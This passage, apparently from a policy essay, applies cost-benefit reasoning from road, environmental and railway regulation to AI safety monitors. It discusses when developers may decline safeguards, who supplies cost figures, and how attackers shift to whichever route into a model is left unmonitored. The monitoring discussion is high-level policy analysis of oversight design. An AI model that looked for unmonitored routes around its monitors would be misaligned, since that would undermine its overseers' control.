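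The sensible response is to give refusals an expiry date. Suppose a safeguard costs $10m, has a benefit worth $4m, and falls in price by 20 per cent a year. After five years it costs $3.3m and passes a ratio test with a factor of 1. If nobody reviews the refusal for ten years, people go without a worthwhile safeguard for five of them.

The cases differ in how easily an omitted safety measure can be added later. A road agency that leaves a sidewalk off a new bridge may be ruling one out for decades. A developer can usually add a monitor at any time to a model it runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights, it can't make anyone use the monitor.

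Benefits can also look different later. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey studied three early environmental decisions and concluded that today's methods of cost-benefit analysis would not have approved rules that now look successful, according to the magazine Regulation (2005). Three cases chosen with hindsight can't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to keep records of refusals as well as approvals.

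### Who controls the figures

The organisation that would pay for a measure often supplies the cost estimate. Graham agrees that firms have a reason to exaggerate. America's workplace safety regulator overestimated the cost of a 1980 rule on cotton dust, partly because it relied too heavily on industry figures.

He adds that some firms have a reason to understate the cost. A company that can comply cheaply may want the regulator to impose the rule on its rivals too, and companies that sell safety equipment also want the rule to pass. A regulator that asks all of them can compare the answers. When car makers and suppliers gave very different prices for airbags, the American road safety regulator took airbag systems apart and priced the materials and labour itself. Its estimates were quite accurate, except for the cost of replacing an airbag after a crash.

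Outsiders can check the cost of AI monitoring in a similar way. Computing power has a market price, so they can estimate what a monitor costs to run if they know how many tokens it reads. The benefit is harder to check, because the developer holds the logs and usually sees the test results first. A cap set as a percentage would avoid arguments about the benefit, but people could still argue about what total the percentage should apply to.

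### What carries over to AI

Several features of the older rules would suit AI with little change. Developers could count only the marginal cost of monitoring, excluding the cost of records they already keep for billing. They could record each refusal of a safety measure and name the manager who approved it. If a cost ceiling applied, they could be required to spend up to it, as in Wisconsin. The British presumption in favour of good practice would also work well for safeguards that have become cheap. Once one company can screen for weapons requests at about 1 per cent of its computing costs, others should need a good reason not to do the same.

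The opportunity-cost argument could work better for AI than for phosphorus plants, because computing power moves easily from one use to another. Suppose monitoring requests for children's stories costs $5m and prevents $1m of harm, while the same computing power would prevent $20m of harm if used to monitor agents with access to tools. Under a version of Graham's risk trading, a regulator would let the developer stop monitoring the story requests only once it had started monitoring the agents. Without that condition, the developer might well use the computing power to train its next model, and OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent for safety research is not an encouraging precedent.

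Railway researchers had hundreds of accidents to study, but there is no comparable record for the AI harms that worry evaluators most. The European code was drafted in the expectation that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, far too few to find out what share of a budget is adequate, even for fairly common harms.

The value of preventing a fatality is also a poor fit for the worst cases, because it applies to small changes in risk and, as Graham notes, does not necessarily hold for larger ones. It may be a reasonable way to value a slightly higher chance of a local accident, but it is little help in estimating what people would pay to avoid a substantial chance that most of them die.

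Unlike protection systems at railway signals, AI safeguards also face opponents who adapt. A criminal may look for the one route into a model that nobody monitors. Suppose there are ten such routes, each with $1m of expected harm, and attackers switch to whichever is still open. Closing nine would prevent none of the $10m in total harm, and then closing the tenth would prevent all of it. A developer that assessed each safeguard separately could reject the last one at $4m because it seemed to prevent only $1m of harm. The developer would need to compare the combined cost of all ten safeguards with the $10m.
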